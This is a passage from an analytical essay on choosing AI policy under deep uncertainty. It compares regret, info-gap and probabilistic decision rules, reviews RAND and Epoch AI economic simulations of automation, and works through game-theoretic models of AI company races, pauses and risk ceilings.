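McPhail and colleagues suggest using a target where there is a hard limit, such as a city that must not run out of water, and regret where people worry about paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. They also suggest giving extreme futures more weight when the consequences of failure are worse. This advice is of limited help for AI policy because the parties disagree about which situation they are in. A company that fears needless regulation will prefer to use regret, while a security ministry will want a hard limit on disasters.

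Looking for a better policy may be more productive than arguing about the measure. Herman and colleagues advise analysts to search for alternatives instead of comparing a list fixed in advance. In the invented example, the stricter adaptive rule, which holds capability to the level of safety progress, scores 7, 2, 2 and 0 in the four futures. It has the best worst case, the smallest maximum regret and the highest average, and it meets the target of 1 in as many futures as the cap does. Even the minister who is 80 percent confident in (8, 9) would give up only 0.06 in expected value by choosing it over light rules (5.87 against 5.93). As before, this assumes that the government can measure safety progress exactly.

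### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory combines a target with a best guess. The analyst starts from the future that seems most reasonable and asks how wrong that guess could be before the policy misses its target:

info-gap robustness(a) = the largest h for which v(a, f) ≥ t in every future f within distance h of the best guess

Suppose the best guess is (8, 9), the target is 1, and growth and safety progress could each be off by as much as *h*. Light rules can tolerate an error of 2. The future could then be (10, 7), where they score 10 − 9 = 1, and any larger error could take them below the target. Adaptive rules can tolerate an error of 5 and the cap an error of 6, so the cap is the most robust by this measure.

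In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dasco (2011) defend this way of choosing as a general standard of rationality. They argue that where nobody can meaningfully specify the probabilities, people who think they are maximising utility may be deceiving themselves and would do better to maximise their protection against a bad result. This standard has some appeal for a regulator who mainly wants to avoid a disaster and can say what would count as one.

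*How to think about an uncertain future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes info-gap as "non probabilistic and non predictive", but the calculation has to start from a best guess. An analyst who trusts a best guess about AI enough to measure everything from it has already gone some way towards a forecast. The guess can also change the ranking. If it is (3, 5) instead of (8, 9), the cap still comes first, with a tolerance of 2, but light rules (1.6) overtake adaptive rules (1). McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison because it tests a policy only near an expected future, which they consider unsuitable for deep uncertainty. They also object that it assumes every uncertainty grows at the same rate.

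### The case for probabilities

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, accepts that the evidence does not settle the probabilities. His advice is to use expected value theory anyway and "do your best with probabilities and values". *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a careful examination of RDM by two philosophers, discusses this advice. At least four good arguments support Broome's position.

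One is that any decision implies odds, whether or not the decision-maker states them. Suppose that only (8, 9) and (8, 3) are possible, so that growth is certainly fast, and let *p* be the chance that safety is strong. The expected values are

light rules: 8p − 7(1 − p) = 15p − 7

fixed cap: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1

adaptive rules: 7p

A minister who declares *p* unknowable and then adopts the cap makes the same choice as someone who thinks *p* is below 1/4. If the minister would be embarrassed to defend that estimate in public, we can fairly ask why the policy is easier to defend. Savage, who invented minimax regret, later formalised this point by proving that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of consistency conditions behaves as if they were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities.

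Minimax regret violates a simple condition of this kind. Suppose someone adds a crash programme of safety research to the invented example, worth 6 in (8, 3) and −10 in the other three futures. Its largest regret is 18, the worst on the list. But it is the best policy in (8, 3), which raises the regret of adaptive rules there to 6 and that of the cap to 5. The cap's largest regret is now smaller than that of adaptive rules, so adding an option the government was never going to choose makes it switch from adaptive rules to the cap. This is a practical weakness as well as a theoretical one, because people in politics can add proposals to a list for tactical reasons.

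Mogensen and Thorstad think the problem counts against measuring success by regret, which RDM studies commonly do. They prefer a fixed target, because adding another option doesn't change whether a policy meets it. They add that a catastrophe is still a catastrophe even if no available policy would have prevented it, but it would not count as a failure when measured by regret.

A second argument is that rough odds carry information that it seems wasteful to ignore. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, light rules have the highest expected value whenever the chance of (8, 9) is above 70 percent. A government with good evidence that the chance is 90 percent would give up expected value by following maximin, which ignores that evidence. Even people who distrust precise estimates usually think some futures are much less likely than others, and decision rules without probabilities can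 use that judgement only to decide which futures to leave out.

The third argument is that worst-case rules depend too much on which futures the analyst lists. If the analyst drops (3, 1) from the table as too far-fetched, the worst cases become −7 for light rules, 1 for the cap and 0 for adaptive rules, and maximin switches to the cap. One person's view of what is plausible has then decided the policy. With probabilities, the analyst could have given that future a small weight instead of either full weight or none.

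The fourth argument is that counting futures already treats the sample as a probability distribution. The share of futures in which a policy meets its target equals its expected value if success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and every future is equally likely. Those equal odds are as much a guess as any others, and they depend on how the analyst set up the sample. For example, adaptive rules average 1.75 and the cap 1.25 in the four-row table, but both average about 1.4 across the whole square of evenly sampled futures.

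The results of sampling a range evenly also depend on how the uncertain quantity is expressed. Suppose an analyst assumes that AI capability doubles every 2 to 10 months. Sampling the doubling time evenly puts 25 percent of the futures below 4 months. Sampling the number of doublings per year evenly over the same range, from 1.2 to 6, puts 62.5 percent of them there. If a policy fails when capability doubles in less than 4 months, its failure rate is therefore 25 percent or 62.5 percent depending on which measure the analyst samples, and most readers would not notice that choice.

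RDM's founders have suggested testing policies over many probability distributions as well as over many futures. In the two-future case, adaptive rules have the highest expected value for every *p* between 1/4 and 7/8, which is 62.5 percent of the possible values. Martin Starr proposed choosing on this basis in the 1960s, and Lempert has cited Starr's rule as an inspiration for RDM's approach. But calculating the percentage this way weights every value of *p* equally, which in effect assumes that *p* is 1/2. Savage made the general objection that anyone who assigns weights to several candidate probabilities can average them into a single probability.

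Mogensen and Thorstad see a possible solution. If thin evidence justifies only a vague opinion, the distributions are parts of that opinion and not rival candidates for the truth, so the weights on them are not probabilities. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. The argument also doesn't help with the more common practice of counting futures, because futures are rival candidates, of which exactly one will happen.

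### Reporting the odds that would change the choice

A defender of RDM can accept much of this and still object to asking for the probabilities at the start. They would first ask which probabilities would change the choice of policy. In the two-future case, the answer follows directly from the formulas. The cap ties with adaptive rules when 3p + 1 = 7p, which gives *p* = 1/4. Adaptive rules tie with light rules when 7p = 15p − 7, which gives *p* = 7/8.

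| Chance that safety is strong | Policy with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Fixed cap |
| Between 1/4 and 7/8 | Adaptive rules |
| Above 7/8 | Light rules |

Two advisers who put *p* at 40 and 80 percent don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose adaptive rules. By the table, anyone who wants light rules has to justify being more than 87.5 percent sure that safety research will keep up. This makes the argument about implied odds useful, because everyone can now inspect those odds.

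RAND researchers have done this with a real model. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in the published version of their article, describe a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and the two together. Using an agent-based model and 1,611 plausible combinations of its parameters, Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was preferable for different probabilities of high damage from climate change and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The tax and subsidy together were preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. A reader needs only a rough opinion about these two probabilities to use the map.

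With fifteen uncertainties, a map of this kind would have too many dimensions to draw, but scenario discovery can reduce the problem to a few conditions. In the invented example, it produced the scenario "fast growth, slow safety", with growth above 5 and safety progress below 5. If all futures inside that scenario are equally likely, and all those outside it are too, light rules have the highest expected value only when the scenario's probability is below about 4.5 percent. The cap is best from there up to about 27 percent, and adaptive rules are best above that. A minister who doesn't know whether the probability is 10 or 50 percent may still be confident that it is more than 5 percent, which is enough to rule out light rules.

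The probabilist's fourth objection still applies, because the equal weights inside and outside the box are assumptions that affect the answer. In the two-future case, the cap was the best choice when safety was likely to be weak. Here, a high chance of slow safety progress favours adaptive rules, because the box includes futures where safety progress is close to zero and even a capability of 4 does great harm. An analyst should therefore vary the weights within the box as well, and report a break-even figure only if it holds up. If it does, most probabilists should be satisfied, since they can compare their own odds with the figure to get an answer.

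### Does deep uncertainty make expected utility useless?

Reddel claims in *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* that expected-utility thinking "becomes useless" without probability distributions. Taken literally, this is close to a truism, because expected utility can't be calculated without probabilities. But the two-future case suggests that it is less common than Reddel implies for people to know so little that the calculation doesn't help. If all the informed estimates of *p* lie between 30 and 80 percent, adaptive rules have the highest expected value throughout that range, so nobody has to pick a single estimate. If the estimates run from 10 to 95 percent, each of the three policies is best somewhere in the range, so expected value alone can't settle the choice.

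Reddel's example is the chance that someone will have built, tested and announced artificial general intelligence by 2039. Reddel doubts that anyone knows this probability but accepts that people may know a plausible range of dates. That range may be enough to decide on some policies, such as a duty to report incidents. But a costly licensing system may be worth having only if artificial general intelligence arrives early in that range. Reddel has a stronger argument against acting on a single best guess. Survey medians have moved too much to rely on a policy that is best only at the median.

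Heal and Millner (2015), two economists writing about climate policy, take a position in between. They recommend methods that use probabilities of different quality without merging them into one summary distribution, so an analyst could treat a well-supported trend differently from a guess. But these methods need their own decision rule, which brings back the old difficulties. One such rule chooses the policy with the highest expected value under the least favourable distribution. If *p* could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, this rule picks the cap, because the cap does best at 10 percent, even though adaptive rules are better over most of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad object that rules like this give the most extreme opinions too much power.

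### Building the probabilities from expert hypotheses

Unlike RDM, the MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) aimed to estimate how likely different outcomes are. Its researchers mapped the hypotheses behind experts' views on AI risk, showing which claims depend on which others. They planned to eventually turn the map into a quantitative model. Experts would supply probabilities for the basic claims, users could replace these with their own, and repeated random sampling would produce probabilities for the conclusions, such as the arrival of transformative AI by a given date or the success of a given method of preventing a catastrophe.

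In practice the two approaches would overlap considerably. The MTAIR team also wanted to see how the payoff of a safety strategy changes if, for example, hardware progress speeds up, and an RDM analyst would ask the same thing. A map of hypotheses has the advantage that it shows where two experts disagree, which a table of sampled parameters doesn't. The approaches differ mainly in how they then handle the disagreement. One option in the MTAIR plan was to use a weighted average of expert opinions. Suppose one expert puts the chance of strong safety at 10 percent and another at 95 percent. In the two-future case, the first would choose the cap and the second light rules. Their average is 52.5 percent, which would favour adaptive rules, a policy neither expert would choose.

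That may be a sensible hedge if the government has no reason to trust one expert over the other. But a minister who sees only the average will not learn that the experts disagree so sharply, or that finding out which of them is right would change the decision. The plan also let users run the model on one expert's opinions at a time, which would be more useful for a decision like this one.

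## Simulation studies of automation, growth and inequality

The clearest application of RDM to AI policy so far is Tobias Sytsma's *Managing AI's Economic Future* (2025), a RAND study that tests 81 policy packages across thousands of futures. RAND published it more than a year before Drescher reported having seen no such modelling in AI governance. The study is still unusual, because most simulations of AI and the economy only show how growth or employment would differ depending on how AI develops, and do not address what a government should do about it.

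### Testing 81 policy packages

Sytsma examined how a government could keep incomes growing while limiting inequality, given that competition between the United States and China may spread AI through the economy before anyone has worked out a coherent policy. The model distinguishes horizontal automation, which moves machines into tasks that people used to do, from vertical automation, which makes machines better at tasks they already do. For example, a bank automates horizontally when it replaces its loan officers with software, and vertically when it later buys software that processes the same applications faster.

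Each policy package combines incentives and disincentives for automation. A government might reward both kinds of automation, or reward one and discourage the other. The futures differ in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks complement one another. Tasks are complements when doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. For example, a warehouse that packs parcels twice as fast gains little if it has no more vans to deliver them.

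Sytsma measured the annual growth in income and inequality, and scored each package on regret and robustness. Robustness here means the share of futures in which a package achieves a desired outcome.

All the best-performing packages include strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Some also strongly encourage horizontal automation, while others moderately restrain it. Which approach does better depends mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself, so officials can concentrate on those two uncertainties before deciding what to do about horizontal automation.

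Several approaches can achieve moderate growth, but fewer work as the growth target rises. Growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy requires increasingly specific technological conditions as well as the right policy, even if the government accepts more inequality. A government with a very high target therefore has to rely on a forecast again, because its policy will work only if the technology develops in the right way.

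Sytsma suggests that governments consider strong incentives for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation, particularly if they want to keep growth at or above its historical rate while managing inequality. RAND's newsletter *Managing AI's Economic Impacts* (2025) quotes Sytsma as saying that policymakers "can make informed choices today" without knowing exactly how AI will develop.

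### How much of the result is built into the model

Splitting automation in two already goes a long way towards this result. A much smaller model than Sytsma's, with invented numbers, shows why. Let β be the share of tasks that machines do, M the total capacity of the machines and L the amount of labour, which stays at 1. If tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a standard formula for output is

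Y = 1 ÷ [β²/M + (1 − β)²/L]

If tasks are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes

Y = [√(βM) + √((1 − β)L)]²

In competitive markets, workers' share of income equals the term containing L, divided by the sum of the two terms inside the brackets. Suppose machines start with half the tasks (β = 0.5) and a capacity of 2 (M = 2). Horizontal automation raises β to 0.6, and vertical automation doubles M to 4.

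| | Output (complements) | Workers' share | Output (substitutes) | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.67 | 67% | 2.91 | 41% |
| Horizontal automation | 2.94 | 47% | 2.99 | 37% |
| Vertical automation | 3.20 | 80% | 4.50 | 33% |
| Both | 4.00 | 64% | 4.76 | 29% |

When tasks are complements, vertical automation raises both output and workers' share of it. Plentiful machine work makes the remaining human tasks the bottleneck, so they pay better. Horizontal automation raises output less and cuts workers' share to 47 percent. An analyst who lets the government influence each kind separately will almost inevitably find that the government should encourage vertical automation.

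When tasks are substitutes, vertical automation still raises output far more than horizontal automation does, but it reduces workers' share to 33 percent, lower than horizontal automation would leave it. The case for vertical automation as a way to limit inequality therefore depends on how far tasks complement one another. The published result probably depends on how much of the sampled range treats tasks as complements, though it doesn't simply follow from assuming that they are, because Sytsma varied how far they complement one another.

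*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* describes another model that separates automation from ordinary technical progress. In that model too, automation always lowers labour's share of income in the long run and ordinary progress does not. This only weakly confirms Sytsma's result, since both models start from a similar distinction. In the *Optimal taxes* simulation of the US economy, the tax and transfer policy that was best for workers during the transition raised their welfare by only 0.7 percent, which suggests that tax policy may not do much for them.

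### Can tax policy tell the two kinds apart?

To follow Sytsma's advice, officials would have to tell vertical automation from horizontal. Sytsma accepts that they lack good ways to do this and calls for research on measures that would work for a firm or an industry.

The distinction is clearer for industrial machinery than for AI. A faster welding robot still only welds, but a bank that upgrades its language model to process loan applications faster may get a model that can also answer the complaints its staff used to handle. The last row of the table shows what could happen if an incentive for vertical automation also causes horizontal automation in this way. With complements, workers' share ends at 64 percent, slightly below where it started, instead of rising to 80 percent as it does under vertical automation alone. Total wages still rise by 44 percent, so workers are better off, but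 the policy no longer reduces inequality.

Firms also automate jobs partially. MIT IDE's *Automation Is Not a Switch* reports on research by Neil Thompson, Martin Fleming and others that treats automation as a continuum from none to full. A company that automates 60 percent of a job one year and 70 percent the next, using an improved version of the same software, has done some of each kind of automation. A simple tax on the use of AI would fall on both kinds.

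Sytsma suggests using existing institutions, including labour organisations, professional standards and the tax system. This may work better than a tax alone because a nurses' association, for example, can probably judge more easily than a tax inspector whether new software improves the monitors on a ward or replaces the people who watch them.

Another argument for restraining automation does not depend on telling the two kinds apart. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) show that if a tax system favours capital over labour, reducing automation at the margin improves welfare. This holds only while the taxes are biased, because under optimal taxes firms would choose the right amount of automation. A government could therefore correct the taxes instead and let firms decide what to automate.

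Even a government that could target vertical automation perfectly might not want the top-ranked package. Sytsma's measures cover only income and inequality, so a package can rank first even if it makes a serious AI accident more likely or gives one company enormous power. Strong incentives to improve automated systems could plausibly do either. The ranking might change if analysts added safety or concentration of power as an outcome measure. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses a separate model to study how a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence could turn into economic dominance, but it does not test the 81 packages against this danger.

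### The futures an earlier study dismissed

Koen Spaanderman had already applied RDM to automation in *Economies of the future* (2018), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Spaanderman simulated the effect of robots and AI on Dutch unemployment and used PRIM to analyse the results. The thesis mainly compares futures, including some in which workers can retrain or move to other kinds of work and some in which they can't.

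In most futures where workers could adapt, unemployment stayed between 2 and 6 percent. It rose significantly only if machines replaced manual and routine work at two to three times the current rate and also took over abstract work, the kind that highly skilled people do. Spaanderman considered this highly improbable. Researchers at the time thought abstract work was hard to automate because it requires creativity, intuition and social skills, and Spaanderman expected machines to replace only 1 to 1.5 percent of it over 20 years. The thesis concluded that technology was very unlikely to increase Dutch unemployment.

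Later evidence has weakened that judgement. *GATE* (2025), a description of an economic model by the AI research group Epoch AI, notes that AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world than in cognitive tasks. Unemployment still may not rise, because firms may adopt the technology slowly and workers may adapt. But the simulation had identified a combination of conditions that mattered, and Spaanderman dismissed it because of an expert consensus. An analyst who thinks a failure is improbable should still report the conditions that would cause it, so that readers can reconsider when the evidence changes.

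Spaanderman's finding on inequality did not need the same judgement, because workers' share of income continued to fall in all the futures considered. It fell by about 0.3 percent a year on the existing trend and by 0.58 percent or more if the decline accelerated. There is still little evidence on employment. RAND concedes in *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025) that even the best analysis gives limited visibility into AI's effects on the labour market.

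### A world of tools and a world of agents

Five months after the study of policy packages, RAND published Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), which compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI systems can do the work themselves, at least as well as people, and can make copies of themselves. Output in the two worlds is

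Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × [A × (L + ωN)]^(1−α)

Here K is physical capital, L the number of human workers, A the level of technology and α a constant set at 0.35. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent is worth. The main difference between the worlds is that firms can increase N by investing in computing hardware, while the human workforce grows by less than 1 percent a year.

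Agents also do research, which raises A. In the model, new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. In Tool World, society can only train more people and give them better tools, while in Agent World it can also add AI researchers, each doing the work of 1 to 20 humans.

Sytsma drew 1,000 futures by Latin hypercube sampling and simulated Agent World and Tool World in each from 2025 to 2045. On average, the economy grew by 5.8 percent a year in Agent World, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 1.8 percent without AI. The gap between the two worlds averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6.

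Sytsma calls the direction of this result unsurprising, because population growth limits Tool World by definition. The parameter ranges also favour agents. ω runs from 1 to 10, which excludes any future where an agent is less productive than an average worker, although Sytsma accepts that current systems may be less productive than that. Tool World still did slightly better in about 2 percent of runs, where agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

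By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs in which it was larger by several orders of magnitude raised this average considerably. Compounding the two worlds' median growth rates, 4.6 and 2.0 percent, over 20 years gives a ratio of about 1.65, which better describes a typical run.

The study also reports a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more by 2045, but only in runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. When they make up less than a quarter, the advantage is small. Sytsma takes this to suggest that partial adoption would capture only a fraction of the benefits.

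Comparing runs with high and low proportions of agents among researchers doesn't show how much a country would gain by raising that proportion from 50 to 90 percent, because nobody in the model chooses it. The proportion is high in runs where investment in hardware is heavy and each agent needs little computing power, and those conditions also raise growth directly by putting more agents to work in production.

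In Sytsma's analysis, the assumption that best predicted the growth gap was the number of agents that a given amount of computing power can support. The range for this number spans a factor of 1,000, and Sytsma classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence. The share of national income that goes into computing hardware also mattered a great deal, and governments can observe and influence that share.

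### The price of keeping AI as a tool

Sytsma then calculated that Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its lower output. This is the total for the whole period to 2045.

The calculation uses a discount rate of 8 percent, so income in 2045 counts for about a fifth as much as the same income in 2025. It also leaves out everything after 2045. If the growth gap continues after that, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

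Agent World also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, and that the economy adopts them without serious disruption or political backlash. These two assumptions make it look better than it might be. In a later primer, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), Sytsma explains that AI's economic effects may take time to appear in full, as those of electricity and the internet did.

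The required benefit falls as the planner becomes more averse to risk, from 2.8 times GDP for the least cautious planner in the study to 1.2 times for the most cautious. This is because a cautious planner gives most weight to the runs with the lowest output, where Agent World has less of an advantage. Slow growth is the only economic risk in these runs. None of them includes a catastrophe that would make the same planner avoid agents altogether.

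It is easy to add one to the calculation. The least cautious planner's utility is proportional to the square root of output, and Tool World would need 23 percent more output to match Agent World. Agent World's expected utility is therefore √1.23, or about 1.11, times that of Tool World. Let *p* be the chance that agents cause a catastrophe that wipes out all output from the start. The two worlds are then equally good when

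(1 − p) × 1.11 = 1

This gives a *p* of about 10 percent. Above that, even a planner who cares only about output before 2045 should prefer tools. The threshold would be higher if the catastrophe came later, and could be lower if the planner also valued human lives or anything after 2045. The more cautious planners in the study have a utility function that assigns negative infinity to an output of zero, so any chance of losing everything would rule out Agent World. This is a property of the function and not evidence about AI. Sytsma also thinks benefits worth 1.2 times GDP could be a low threshold if the danger is human extinction.

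The study also estimates that if agents could start copying themselves one year earlier, the median benefit would be about 60 percent of GDP, or roughly 5 percent per month. Sytsma divides the benefit that justifies Tool World, 120 percent of GDP, by this monthly figure and concludes that safety measures causing a delay of more than about 24 months would cost more than that benefit.

A government shouldn't rely on that limit. The value of gaining a year ranges from 20 percent of GDP at the 5th percentile of the runs to 380 percent at the 95th, so the same division gives a maximum delay of six years in the first case and less than four months in the second.

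Sytsma's study compares two futures, although they resemble two policies. A real law restricting AI agents would cost money to enforce, and developers might evade it or move abroad. In Tool World, AI stays a tool without any of these problems. The results therefore concern the value of a future with only tools, which may differ greatly from the value of a law intended to bring it about.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

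GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) lets users vary its assumptions. Epoch AI built it as an integrated assessment model, which joins models from different fields so that each affects the others. It has three parts. The first converts investment in chips and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. The second estimates which tasks AI can automate with that computing power and how much work it can do on them. The third calculates the resulting output, part of which people reinvest in AI, and the cycle begins again.

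Users can change the model's settings on an interactive website, including how much computing power full automation would require, how abruptly AI moves from automating a few tasks to automating most of them, and how far tasks complement one another. They can also choose whether displaced workers all move to other tasks or all leave the workforce. Epoch AI supplies preset values, including low, median and high estimates from the literature, and users can save and compare several runs. This is exploratory modelling done by hand, and unlike an RDM study, it does not include a list of policies or a search for the conditions in which they fail.

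In GATE, AI can take on more tasks (the extensive margin, similar to horizontal automation) or do more work on tasks it already performs (the intensive margin, similar to vertical automation). Both depend on the same stock of effective compute. If a government subsidised chips to encourage vertical automation, companies could use some of them to train more capable systems, which could then displace more people.

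GATE cannot be used to repeat Sytsma's study of inequality, though, because it has only one representative household and does not calculate wages or prices. It also has no competing companies, and a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximise the household's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the future perfectly. In an optional version, the planner starts with several theories of how computing power leads to automation, gives each a probability and discards those that prove inconsistent with events.

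The two models also differ in their sources of growth. Sytsma's agents speed up research across the whole economy, while GATE includes AI research but leaves out AI's effect on other technology. Epoch AI thinks this omission may make GATE's growth estimates too low. *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review published by the New Zealand government, finds that growth estimates range from small gains to a transformed economy, depending on whether AI mainly automates existing tasks or accelerates research. This doubt about what form a model should take, known as structural uncertainty, is a reason to test the same policies in both models. Analysts would still need another source for the effect on public budgets. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine that effect through four scenarios in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

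Epoch AI suggests that researchers could use GATE to study policies such as a cap on large training runs or a tax on hardware. In GATE's basic version, the planner chooses the best path for consumption and AI does no harm, so a cap that has any effect can only make the result worse. GATE could therefore help estimate the economic loss from a cap, but not the benefit, unless someone adds the dangers of AI to the model.

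## Models of AI races, pauses and international agreements

In 2026, economists published several models that, unlike GATE, include the dangers of AI. They used the models to work out when companies or countries would hold back and how much a pause would reduce the risk.

Some of these models are simple enough to solve with algebra, which gives the exact condition under which companies race. That condition holds for every value of the parameters, including values that nobody would have sampled. An ensemble, by contrast, might show that companies race in 60 percent of the runs, and the analyst would then use scenario discovery to look for the conditions behind those runs. However, only very simple models can be solved with algebra.

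### When competing companies would slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising AI companies that face no regulation. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is also between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both companies stay at or below that level. Once either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Until then, company *i* earns

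profit = e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

Suppose both companies start exactly at the safe level, and the risk is a constant λ whenever they are above it. If they discount future profits at rate *r*, the expected value of those profits, per unit of current profit, is

both keep pace with safety: 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]

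both race: 1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + λ]

Both companies are better off slowing down together when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Each loses α for every unit of capability it forgoes, but regains β because its rival slows down too. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full α per unit, so slowing down benefits it only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

These two thresholds separate three regions. One of the paper's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which give thresholds of 0.5 and 1.

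| Risk (λ) | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

A pair of strategies is stable, or an equilibrium, if neither company can gain by changing only its own strategy. When λ is 0.9, pacing and racing are both stable, although both companies would be 16 percent better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a company slightly in the lead that slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. A government might only have to help the companies coordinate when both pacing and racing are stable, but it would have to change their incentives if only racing were.

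Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because companies give up less growth by waiting for safety. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so at a risk of 0.3 only pacing is stable, where before only racing was. Restraint would also be easier if companies counted some of the harm to everyone else. In the model they care only about their own lost profits, so they may race even when society would be much better off if they didn't.

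If capability starts far above the safe level, the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The two companies in the model also agree on how large the risk is, but real companies might not. A company that thinks λ is 0.3 has no reason to accept a pause that its rival thinks is in both their interests.

### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

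Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring in profits and create risk. A company that breaks a mutual slowdown can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts.

With the values above and a constant λ of 0.9, the value of secretly racing works out as

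0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

Without a lag this is 0.345, well below the 0.400 from pacing. It passes 0.400 when the lag reaches about 0.61, on a scale where a racing company gains one unit of capability per unit of time. If λ is 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.09. A joint slowdown is therefore most fragile when the danger is barely large enough to justify it. Companies can't sustain one at all when λ is below 0.5. When λ is at least 1, they can sustain one however long the lag is.

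This is a good argument for making companies disclose what their internal models can do. It doesn't show how quickly they would need to disclose it, because the units of time are arbitrary and nobody has estimated α, β or λ.

### A worked example that became a calibration

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever anyone does, so a pause can't produce more safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, instead lets a laboratory divide its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan also assigns the model numerical values in months and percentages.

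*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, describes four ways the US government could slow AI development. One is to limit the risk each company may create. In the post's example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. If independent assessors enforce the limit, the chance falls to about 40 percent. Spread over 18 months and three companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

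The AI Futures Project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. It had spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals. Gan likewise says that the resulting numbers show what these judgements imply and are not estimates.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
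| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe with a risk limit | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Time for a rival to catch up if the leader stops | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Time for computing power to double | 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Shares for capability, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Gan's assumption |
| Later risk removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Calculated from the 75% and 40% |

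The model has three main equations:

growth of capability = φ(F) × √(xK)

growth of safety knowledge = σ × y(s)

risk per month = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of capability] × e^(−S)

*F* is capability, which runs from 0 to 1 over the period, and *K* is total computing power, of which shares *x* and *s* go to capability and safety research. The function φ speeds up research as AI improves, and *y* gives safety research diminishing returns. Danger comes both from using a model of a given capability (*h*) and from each step to a stronger one (*k*). Safety knowledge *S* reduces both.

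The most important number is σ, the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan derives it by treating the fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause. These chances correspond to total risks of −ln(0.25) = 1.39 and −ln(0.60) = 0.51. If a year of safety research makes that difference, each month must remove about 8.3 percent of all later risk.

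### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

A regulator in Gan's model wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month across three companies, or about 1.6 percent for each. Without any safety knowledge (*S*), the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so *S* must reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. With all computing power devoted to safety, *S* grows by 0.236 a month, so reaching that level takes 17.2 months.

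The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's fitted value, no rule lets the laboratory keep both promises, whatever order it does things in. Algebra is useful here because no number of simulation runs could show that every possible rule fails.

Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow the original development path with an eighth of that power and use the rest for safety. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and in the model computing power still doubles every six months. A real company with no customers might struggle to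 pay for that growth. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of safety research at the start is enough, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years' services instead of 13 percent.

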